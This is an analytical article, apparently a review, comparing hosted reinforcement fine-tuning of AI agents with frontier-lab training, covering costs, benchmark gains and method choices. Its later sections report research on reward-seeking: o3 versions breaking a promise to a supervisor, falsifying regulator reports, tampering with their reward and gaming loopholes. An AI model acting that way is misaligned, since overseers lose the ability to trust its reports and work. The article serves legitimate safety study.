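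This is weak evidence about Agent RFT, which came later. The earlier service trained single responses, so Jesson's two retail conversations became 23 separate decisions. In the terminal task, a judge model compared each command with the one in a successful recording, and o4-mini never received the result of its own command. The two methods also trained different base models. Two conversations is also well below the several dozen examples OpenAI recommended for Agent RFT. Jesson estimated that reinforcement training on the full retail dataset would have cost about $10,600, compared with $29 for supervised training.

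The price gap of 100 to 700 times partly reflects OpenAI's charge of $100 per hour of training. The gap is much smaller on a service that bills by the token. At Tinker's prices for Qwen3.8-27B, training once on a transcript as long as the earlier 20-turn example costs about $0.17. A group of eight rollouts costs $2.38, or 14 times as much, not counting any charges for tools and graders.

### More reliable on the same tasks

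Microsoft's ThinkingBox results are the best documented, but Microsoft trained the models on its own GPUs, so the results are evidence about the method and not about any hosted service. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of the 507 benchmark tasks. Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate rose by nine points, about four times the standard error of the increase. The model improved in all five business domains, with gains ranging from 4 points in retail to 15 in IT support for a bank.

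Consistency improved more than the average did, since the trained model passed all 20 attempts on nearly three times as many tasks as before. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, reports that the number of tasks the model passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. That drop could easily be chance, but training clearly did not teach the model to pass many new tasks. Microsoft's researchers think the model came to favour approaches that already worked, which agrees with what *DeepSeekMath* and Verma found on mathematics.

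The choice of training tasks probably contributed to this pattern. Li and colleagues first ran the untrained model on a larger set of tasks and estimated its chance of success on each. They dropped tasks that it would probably solve less than 8% or more than 90% of the time, which left 187. This avoids paying for groups in which every attempt gets the same score, but the model hardly practised on tasks it could not already do.

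The researchers also trained a LoRA adapter for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which is closer to how SageMaker and Tinker customers train. The agent's average score rose from 5.7% to 13.3%. More than half of the gain came from retail, and the agent still failed over 96% of attempts in two of the five domains.

Twenty attempts per task measure a trained model precisely, but Li and colleagues describe only one training run for each model, so it is unclear whether a second run would produce an equally good one. Outsiders would have trouble repeating the training because Microsoft has not published the 187 tasks. When PyTorchKR tried to follow the published procedure in late October 2026, a repository it needed was unavailable.

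### Results from Tinker

The strongest published result from Tinker is for writing database queries. Zhu, Jin and colleagues worked with Thinking Machines to train ReViSQL-K2.6, which turns English questions into SQL (*Putting Task Expertise into RL*, 2026). The model writes 16 queries, groups those that return the same result, and takes one from the largest group. On an expert-checked benchmark, this method beat the human score of 92.96% and cost $0.56 per question. ReViSQL-K2.6 was also more accurate than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, at 12–15% of their cost.

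Much of the improvement may come from better data. The researchers audited 2,500 examples from a popular training set and found that 52.1% of the reference queries were wrong. A grader that used those references would have penalised many correct answers, so the researchers trained on corrected examples. They also changed the reward to address cases where a query gets the right result for the wrong reason. The model seems to write each query directly from the prompt, without trying it on the database first, so the result provides little evidence about training over many turns.

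AfterQuery, a training-data company, trained a multi-turn agent on Tinker. It taught GPT-OSS-20B to work in a terminal for up to 20 turns, first with supervised training and then with reinforcement learning in groups of 16. The reward on held-out tasks rose for about 30 steps and then levelled off. AfterQuery kept the checkpoint with the highest held-out reward.

Choosing a checkpoint this way makes sense, but its score on those tasks will then overstate its performance. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent error of about 3 points, the highest score will be 4.6 points too high on average. A fair test needs a third set of tasks that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

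Thinking Machines also publishes results from its customers. Chroma, which makes search software, used supervised training and reinforcement learning to turn GPT-OSS-20B into a search agent called Context-1. Glean, a workplace-search company, reports that its trained model, Waldo, reduced the time per call from about three seconds to a quarter of a second. Most of that saving probably comes from using a smaller or faster model. In such cases, training makes the new model accurate enough to replace the old one.

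Trained agents need to be tested, because a higher training reward doesn't always mean a better agent. *Teaching an LLM to Explore* (Alshehri, 2026) describes three runs that trained Qwen3-8B to search documents with different rewards. The run with the lowest training reward produced the best model. In the other two, the agent had found a shortcut to the extra rewards for intermediate steps.

Some researchers use Tinker only for supervised training, as in *Pioneer Agent* and apparently in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026). The second paper tested each condition in a single run of 50 tasks because more would have cost too much. With so few tasks, a score of 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 79% to 96%.

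For SageMaker, the main published result is AWS's own on SOP-Bench, for which AWS gives no starting scores.

| Task | Base model | Training data | Reward | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose files to edit (Cognition) | Not named | About 100 or 1,000 requests | F1 of the chosen files | Up 5 or 10 points; planning down from 8–10 steps to 4 | Hang and Zhou, OpenAI |
| Answer questions about code (Qodo) | GPT-5 | About 1,000 questions | Recall of relevant facts | Recall up from 0.68 to 0.74 | Hang and Zhou, OpenAI |
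| Extract names from text | o4-mini | 10 examples | Judge model | Better, but supervised training on more data did best | Jesson, TensorZero |
| Work in a terminal | o4-mini | 2 conversations | Judge model | Better | Jesson, TensorZero |
| Retail customer service | o4-mini | 2 conversations | Probably a judge model | Worse | Jesson, TensorZero |
| Business workflows (ThinkingBox) | Qwen3.8-27B, all weights | 187 tasks | Correct final records | Average up from 51.7% to 60.8%; passed 20 of 20 on 107 tasks, up from 38 | Li and colleagues; Kundu and Milletari, Microsoft |
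| Business workflows (ThinkingBox) | Qwen3.5-9B, adapter | 157 tasks | Correct final records | Average up from 5.7% to 13.3% | Li and colleagues, Microsoft |
| Write SQL queries (ReViSQL) | Apparently Kimi-K2.6 | Corrected public examples | Correct query result, with adjustments | Above 92.96% when choosing from 16 queries | Zhu and colleagues, with Thinking Machines |

### Would a cheaper method have worked as well?

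Hang and Zhou compared Cognition's and Qodo's agents only with their untrained versions. OpenAI told customers to improve the prompt and the tools before training, but it is unclear how much these two companies had improved theirs. That can affect the measured gain. On SOP-Bench, for example, some of the gain may have come from correcting a faulty prompt.

Comparing a trained agent only with the untrained model also doesn't show how well supervised training would have worked. *SRPO* (2026) tests both GRPO and supervised training on Qwen3-8B, averaging results over five random seeds. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GRPO raised the success rate from 42.3% to 51.2%, while supervised training on expert transcripts raised it to 56.8%. Supervised training also did better on household tasks (68.4% against 62.7%) and software repairs (24.3% against 22.1%). GRPO did better only on programming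 problems. The paper promotes a third method, so its researchers had little reason to tune GRPO carefully, and many companies do not have expert transcripts. Even so, a customer who does have them should try supervised training first.

Reinforcement learning may still produce an agent that copes better when tools behave unexpectedly. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested reinforcement-trained and supervised models with altered tools. Changing the format of the tools' results caused little trouble for either kind. When the tools redirected the agent, the reinforcement-trained models scored above 0.86 on a measure of how actively they kept exploring, while the supervised models fell to nearly zero. A company whose tools change often might accept a lower benchmark score in return for more active exploration, although exploring does not guarantee a right answer.

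Many projects use both supervised training and reinforcement, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement contributed. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) first trained its model on 3,000 successful transcripts from Kimi K2.6, because the untrained model rarely solved the 363 training tasks. For projects like this one, Chroma's and AfterQuery's, the useful comparison is between the model after supervised training and the same model after reinforcement.

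### Tests from the same environment

The usual precaution is to keep some tasks out of training and test on those. Surge AI, another data company, points out that this cannot show whether a model has adapted to quirks of the environment. Held-out tasks use the same tools, grader and templates as the training tasks, so a model that learns to exploit any of these will score higher on both.

ThinkingBox only partly avoids this problem. PyTorchKR found that Microsoft's notes in the code repository describe the benchmark as new tasks from the same workflow domains, and disclaim the claim in the training release announcement that it tests unfamiliar domains. Microsoft did simulate the customer with different models, GPT-5 Chat in training and GPT-5.4-mini in the benchmark, so the gain is unlikely to depend on the behavior of one simulated customer.

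A company with a single support desk may only need to test a model in the environment where it was trained, provided that environment closely resembles the real one. Testing in other environments matters more when someone claims that training made a model better at using tools in general. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) trained a model to operate desktop software on 74 tasks, then tested it on 48 held-out tasks from the same programs and 89 from programs outside the training set. Without a bonus for using tools, none of the settings the researchers tried improved accuracy on either set. Each setting had only one run, but the result is a reminder that reinforcement fine-tuning can fail to help, and vendors' talks are unlikely to include customers for whom it failed.

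None of the results in the table includes a test of whether training harmed unrelated abilities. A refund agent has little need for chemistry, but it would matter if it became worse at answering in Spanish or at refusing to disclose another customer's address. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization* cites evidence that LoRA preserves more of a model's original abilities than full fine-tuning does. That is some reassurance for customers of SageMaker and Tinker, but ThinkingBox's best result came from full fine-tuning.

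### Would a newer model have closed the gap?

ThinkingBox allows a fairly direct comparison between training a model and waiting for a newer one. Besides the two models in the table, Li and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba had released in April 2026. With the adapter, the model scored 53.2%. Qwen3.8-27B, a model of the same size released that August, scored 51.7% with no training on these tasks, and the difference is within the margin of error. On average, switching to the newer model would have helped about as much as the training did, but the results varied by domain. The trained older model scored 12 points higher on car insurance and 11 points lower on the bank's IT support.

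Training the newer model raised its score by another nine points. A company that keeps its tasks and grader can therefore move to a better base model and train again, but it has to pay for each run. Cognition and Qodo may soon have to decide whether to retrain, since OpenAI is about to retire the original GPT-5.

Larger models without special training are still more reliable. In PyTorchKR's comparison, the trained Qwen3.8-27B had a slightly higher average than GPT-6 Astra (60.8% against 58.3%), but it passed all 20 attempts on only 107 tasks, compared with 231 for GPT-6 Astra and 241 for Claude Opus 5.5. A company that wants the most reliable agent would do better with one of the larger models, while one with many thousands of tickets a day might prefer the smaller model if it costs much less to run.

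## How close does hosted training come to what AI labs do?

AI labs also use reinforcement learning to teach their general-purpose models to use tools. Their runs follow the same cycle of rollouts, rewards and updates as a customer's run on SageMaker or Tinker, often with the same formulas. But a lab trains on many kinds of task, usually for much longer, and controls every stage from the raw model onward. Most customers start from a lab's finished model and train it for one job.

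### The two kinds of run in numbers

Labs that release their models' weights often also describe how they trained the models. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3.2, released in December 2025, on about 85,000 agent tasks in more than 1,800 environments. Its post-training (the stages after the initial training on text) used more than 10% as much computing power as the initial training. MiniMax, another Chinese lab, finished the reinforcement learning for its M1 model in 2025 after three weeks on 512 GPUs, and put the rental cost at $534,700.

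Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model that uses 35 billion parameters for each token. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the training recipe for a 550-billion-parameter model, has seven datasets. Judging by their names, these include tasks with checkable answers, instruction following, human preferences, reasoning and software engineering. The software stage needs a separate container image for each task.

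| | Hosted training | Labs that publish their methods |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Usually a finished model: up to 31 billion parameters among SageMaker's open models, up to 2.8 trillion on Tinker | The lab's own model, before or between stages of post-training |
| Weights trained | A LoRA adapter | Usually all of them |
| Environments | Usually one | More than 1,800 (DeepSeek) |
| Training steps | 50 by default on SageMaker, at most 1,000 | Many thousands (Microsoft AI) |
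| Cost of a run | About $15,200 for 51,200 twenty-turn rollouts of Qwen3.8-27B at Tinker's prices | $534,700 (MiniMax M1) |
| Length | At most 8,192 tokens per output on SageMaker; up to 256K tokens per conversation on Tinker | Up to 80,000 tokens of output per problem (MiniMax M1) |
| Algorithm | A menu on SageMaker; the user's own loop on Tinker | The lab's choice |
| Raw reasoning and checkpoints | Available on Tinker for the user's own run | Available to the lab |

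The difference in scale is partly due to budgets rather than the services. A SageMaker job with every setting at its maximum would run 1,000 steps of 128 tasks, with 32 rollouts per task, or about 4.1 million rollouts. At the same price per rollout, that would cost about $1.2 million, more than twice MiniMax's bill.

Most customers would get little for that money, because an agent can learn only so much from a single environment. AfterQuery's terminal agent stopped improving after about 30 steps, and AWS expects its Wordle model to level off within 100. Microsoft AI, by contrast, reports long, log-linear improvement, with each tenfold increase in training bringing roughly the same gain. A lab can probably keep training usefully for thousands of steps partly because it has thousands of different things to train on.

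These comparisons leave out the labs with the strongest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of their leading models, the environments they train on, or the number of rollouts and amount of computing power in a run, so outsiders cannot tell whether their runs are twice or a hundred times as large as DeepSeek's.

AI labs do publish some findings about how training affects behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites one from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training rollouts, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Outsiders can learn from such reports that a trait exists, but not which training environments produced it.

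### Similar algorithms, harder engineering

One reason to think hosted training is close to lab training is that users can run algorithms the labs have published. SageMaker's default advantage method, GRPO, comes from DeepSeek, and its CISPO loss comes from MiniMax's M1 report. On Tinker, a user can implement a new formula the day a lab publishes it.

Fireworks AI argues that labs stood out because their infrastructure produced the same numbers in training and in sampling, and that their algorithms were never better. For a fresh rollout, the importance ratio should be exactly 1. But one program usually generates the text while another computes the gradients, and they round numbers differently. Even a single program can give slightly different results depending on how many requests it handles at once, because that changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers. These differences move the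 ratio slightly away from 1, as if an older version of the model had produced the rollout, and the error can build up over a long run.

Fireworks sells a service that removes this mismatch, starting with the model GLM-5.2, so it has an interest in calling infrastructure the hard part. *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground*, by Patronus AI, a company that tests AI systems, gives the argument some support. It describes how engineers attached a LoRA adapter to the same model and trained it to play a level of Super Mario Bros., which involved infrastructure work that a Tinker customer pays to avoid. The model has 744 billion parameters, which take about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. The engineers compressed them to four bits each, or about 370 gigabytes, but the model still did not fit in the available memory at first. They also had to fix faults in how the software loaded the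 model across several machines.

A company can also rent only part of the infrastructure. For example, Fireworks AI generates rollouts for trillion-parameter models, and the models' owners update all the weights with a trainer of their choice. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used this service for its Composer 2 model.

Prime Intellect both trains its own models and sells hosted training. *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* describes how it ran reinforcement learning on up to 512 H200 GPUs, starting from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air. The company then released the training software, the recipe and many of the environments. Its hosted service offers training for Nvidia's models, as *Post-Training Nemotron 3 on Lab* describes. Training for a narrower purpose can require far less hardware. Snowflake's *Arctic RL* reports a production run on 32 H200 GPUs for a model that writes database queries.

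### Can an adapter learn as much as the whole model?

Hosted services mostly train adapters, while labs usually train every weight. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines found that an adapter is large enough to hold what the model learns in training, at least on mathematics problems with one answer each. The comparison used each method's best learning rate, which was about ten times higher for adapters. A customer who copies a lab's learning rate into an adapter run may therefore wrongly conclude that adapters learn less.

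The study counts one bit per pass-or-fail score, so SageMaker's default run of 51,200 rollouts supplies at most 51,200 bits. A rank-32 adapter for the study's 8-billion-parameter model has about 96 million parameters, or nearly 1,900 for each bit. Even ten million rollouts would supply far fewer bits than the adapter has parameters. If the argument is right, it applies to lab runs as well as small ones.

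The count is less convincing for agents. It assumes that the model gets new information only through the score, which is reasonable when the model answers a math problem from its own reasoning. But a support agent also reads tool results. Suppose it learns from an error message that refunds above $50 need approval, repeats this in its reasoning, and then resolves the ticket. The loss mask excludes the error message, but the update still makes the model's own sentence about the $50 limit more likely. The model has then learned more than one bit from the rollout. Thinking Machines used single-answer problems, so its results can't measure how much this adds.

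Later work supports the idea that reinforcement learning makes simple changes to a model. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) splits the difference between a model's weights before and after training into rank-1 pieces of decreasing size. Keeping only the largest piece recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The published version covers 13 models and ten algorithms.

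The largest piece also changed along an almost straight line during training, so the researchers could extrapolate from an early part of the run. This made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

This test differs from Thinking Machines' because showing that a finished update compresses to rank 1 does not prove that a trainer restricted to rank 1 would have found the same update. Both studies measured reasoning, not long tool use. ThinkingBox does not settle the question for agents either, because Microsoft trained all the weights of one model and adapters for two others, so it did not compare the two methods on the same model.

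An adapter is probably enough for a customer who only wants a higher score on one job. But a researcher who wants to know what else training did to the model should be more careful, because Shuttleworth and colleagues found structural differences.

### A finished model and one environment

The stronger argument that the gap is large is that a customer's run makes only a small adjustment to a model the lab has already trained extensively. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, searched several times per question before Tinker's search recipe trained it, because Alibaba had already trained it to use tools. Tinker does offer two Qwen base models, which have not been through the full post-training, but a customer who picks one has to supply the missing stages.

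In principle, a Tinker user could also train on many environments, and many are available on the Environments Hub. Each one still needs working tools, reliable resets and a grader that the model cannot fool. DeepSeek used more than 1,800 environments, and even one can take a lot of attention, as Amazon's broken correctness score and Mako's six kinds of cheating show.

Training on several tasks together is also harder than training on one, as AWS's engineers found on SOP-Bench. A lab can get around this by training a specialist model for each domain and then using them all to teach a single model. DeepSeek did this for V3.2, and NVIDIA's recipe has a separate software-engineering "teacher". A hosted run on one environment resembles training one of these specialists, without the lab's later step of combining them.

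### Ultramarine, a broader run by an outside company

Paper Instruments, a company that trains models for office work, tried something between the two. Its *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes "large-scale" reinforcement learning on GLM-5.3 Flash, a finished open model with 320 billion parameters that Tinker also offers. The tasks cover finance, law, consulting and operations. Each task calls for a document such as a memo or a litigation chronology, so the grader cannot simply compare the result with a right answer.

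Paper Instruments generated all its training tasks synthetically, with a separate process for each field. It had considered training on records of real users at work but decided against it because users' requests can be ambiguous. For example, a user who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue. A grader built from that user's conversation would mark down an agent that ranked them by market value, although the request allows either. Tasks written by experts avoid this ambiguity but cost too much to produce in large numbers.

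This seems to conflict with OpenAI's advice to train on tasks that match real traffic, but the two approaches probably serve different purposes. A support desk wants its agent to learn the desk's unstated preferences, whereas a model sold to many companies should not learn the preferences of one.

A judge model scores each document against a list of criteria, and wording those criteria takes most of the effort. In one example, a memo about a forecast has to separate what the board can approve now from what a lawyer still has to clear. A criterion that required the phrase "sole forecast basis" would reject two of three good answers. One that required only "a useful forecast update" would also accept three answers that left out half the point. The task's actual criterion specifies the two groups of decisions but doesn't require particular wording.

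Paper Instruments reports these scores:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 Flash | Ultramarine 1 Flash | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI Knowledge Work (the company's own) | 52.0 | 59.3 | 7.3 |
| JobBench | 56.3 | 62.9 | 6.6 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 4.2 |
| FrontierFinance | 50.7 | 53.3 | 2.6 |
| DiligenceBench | 48.2 | 50.6 | 2.4 |
| AutomationBench | 48.8 | 50.2 | 1.4 |

The average gain is 4.1 points, or 3.4 without the company's own benchmark. Improvement on all six benchmarks is better evidence of general skill than a gain in one environment. But some of the base model's scores appear to be published figures, so the two models may not always have run in the same harness.

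Ultramarine scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the company's benchmark and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19. But GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 58.3 at $0.11 per task, so a buyer could have got nearly the same result from a lab's cheap model with no special training. Ultramarine's makers do plan to release its weights, which would let customers run it themselves.

Paper Instruments rents at least part of its infrastructure. Mlejnsky (2026), writing for the cloud company E2B in *How Paper Instruments uses E2B to cut idle GPU time*, says that E2B's sandboxes run thousands of the firm's rollouts at once. Paper Instruments prepares each environment, saves a snapshot of its files and memory, and starts hundreds of rollouts from that snapshot, so they all begin in the same state without repeating the set-up. It keeps the agent and the grader completely separate to prevent cheating.

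The firm's work shows that a company outside the large labs can train across several fields when it starts from one of their models. Its co-founder mentions GRPO and CISPO as the kind of algorithm it runs, the same two that SageMaker offers. But Mlejnsky does not name Ultramarine or say who operates the training machines, so this is not evidence that a hosted trainer can produce such a model.

### Four versions of o3 from one training run

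The difference between hosted and lab training also matters to researchers who study how reinforcement learning affects an agent's motives. They worry especially about reward-seeking, or acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards even when users or developers want something else. Ordinary tests rarely reveal it because a good grader rewards what the developer wants, so a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike.

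Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows a grader or its users by changing what it believed each preferred. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented articles, memos and training manuals describing a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, using about 20 million tokens for each copy. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write code in different styles, and the size of the difference measures how strongly it follows the grader.

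The documents had to describe both sides' preferences. In early trials, when the documents described only one side's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, which tested four versions of o3 from successive stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the others. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the models had not simply become more responsive to authority of any kind.

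In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
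|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it predicted would earn reward. The same was true in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

The evidence is limited because all four versions come from a single run, and the growth was clear on two of the four main coding tests but mixed on the other two. Later versions might also absorb the documents better, although the researchers checked this and several other explanations and found that none was enough to explain the growth.

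### What outsiders cannot reproduce

This study needed several versions of a model from one of a lab's training runs, permission to train those versions further, and their raw reasoning. OpenAI's customers had none of these. They could use only the finished model, even before OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning platform. OpenAI also does not show developers its models' full reasoning.

Reading the models' raw reasoning would not have been enough on its own. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 each wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts. The contrast in the honesty experiment appeared only after the researchers changed the models' beliefs.

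Tinker gives users all three kinds of access, but only for their own runs. A user can save the adapter at every step, read every token, and train any saved version again. Højmark and colleagues used this access to check their measurement method. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and then tested whether the method could distinguish the copies. It mostly could, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

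An outsider cannot reconstruct the training that happened before a model's release. The original GPT-OSS-120B already sided with the grader by an average of 33 percentage points in one of the coding-style tests, while Kimi K2.5 did so by only 2. A hosted run can show whether further training raises those numbers, but not when GPT-OSS-120B came to side with the grader during OpenAI's training or which environments were responsible.

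### Does more varied training favour reward-seeking?

A run on one environment may also select for different traits than training on many. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The paper, by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

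The double-charge ticket shows how training can spread a trait that the grader never checks. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a population's average trait to how closely the trait goes together with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, the advantage takes the place of reproductive success. For a small update, in simplified form,

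change in the trait ∝ covariance(trait, advantage)

Suppose the agent apologises in the successful attempt and in one of the three failures. Those two attempts have advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, so the covariance over all four attempts is (1.73 − 0.58) / 4 = +0.29. The update makes apologising more likely, even though the apology had no effect on the refund. Over many groups, such chance associations cancel out unless apologies and correct refunds tend to occur together.

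The paper first tests the equation on an artificial policy whose reward depends on one hidden quality of each action. Actions can also have a second trait that does not affect the reward. Training made this trait more common when it was positively correlated with the quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If no action had the trait, training could not change how common it was. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

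That last condition is important for hosted training. An order database has no test files, so a support agent will never learn during training that reading the tests raises its reward, while an agent that a lab trains on thousands of coding tasks has many chances to learn this.

The variety of environments might have an effect of its own, by favoring general strategies over habits that suit only one environment. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of whatever earned the reward by 1.05. A habit specific to one environment starts at odds of 1 to 100, and the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards starts at 1 to 1,000,000. After 400 updates in one environment, the odds of the specific habit are still 10,000 times as high as those of the general strategy. If the 400 updates are spread evenly across 100 environments instead, each specific habit is reinforced only four times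 and its odds rise by 22%, while the general strategy is reinforced all 400 times and its odds reach about 300 to 1.

*Physics of RL* explores a more careful model of this kind. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. This threshold is close to a straight line when initial frequency and training diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer always multiplies the diversity needed by roughly the same factor.

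Both calculations assume that reward-seeking works everywhere and that other habits do not transfer. But reading error messages carefully is also useful in almost every environment, so varied training should favour that habit too. Which general strategy becomes dominant depends on how common each one is at the start and how much reward it earns, and neither toy model can predict the outcome for a real agent.

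The o3 results are consistent with the prediction, but they do not isolate the effect of variety. The model also became more capable and spent longer in training as the run went on, and either change alone could have made it more reward-seeking. A proper test would hold the number of rollouts constant and vary the number of environments. Tinker users could try this on a small scale with public environments, though a hundred short text tasks would still be much less varied than a lab's collection.

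### Traits that small runs can produce

A narrow run that shows no reward-seeking is therefore weak evidence that a lab's run would show none. A positive result is more informative, and small runs have produced several.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trains models in four environments, each with a deliberate loophole. In one, the model can tamper with its own reward, and in another it grades its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. That training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Both models had come to pay more attention to graders even in tasks where there was nothing to cheat on. The size of the effect differed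 greatly between the two, so a result from one model may not carry over to another.

Outsiders have also used hosted training to repeat a lab's experiment on good traits. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios, and reported that the model's behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover. OpenAI did not release its environments, and Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on Tinker with a rank-32 adapter for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The total was 51,200 rollouts, the same as in SageMaker's default run.

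They reproduced OpenAI's main results. The model improved in areas it had not trained on and on separate alignment benchmarks, and it was better at resisting prompts that told it to play a harmful character. An adapter and a modest training run were evidently enough to produce an effect that OpenAI had found with its own resources.

The same method had much weaker effects on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling 2 Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that these models had less room to improve, or needed better training data than the pair could generate. Without OpenAI's environments, they cannot tell whether OpenAI's version would have worked on these models.
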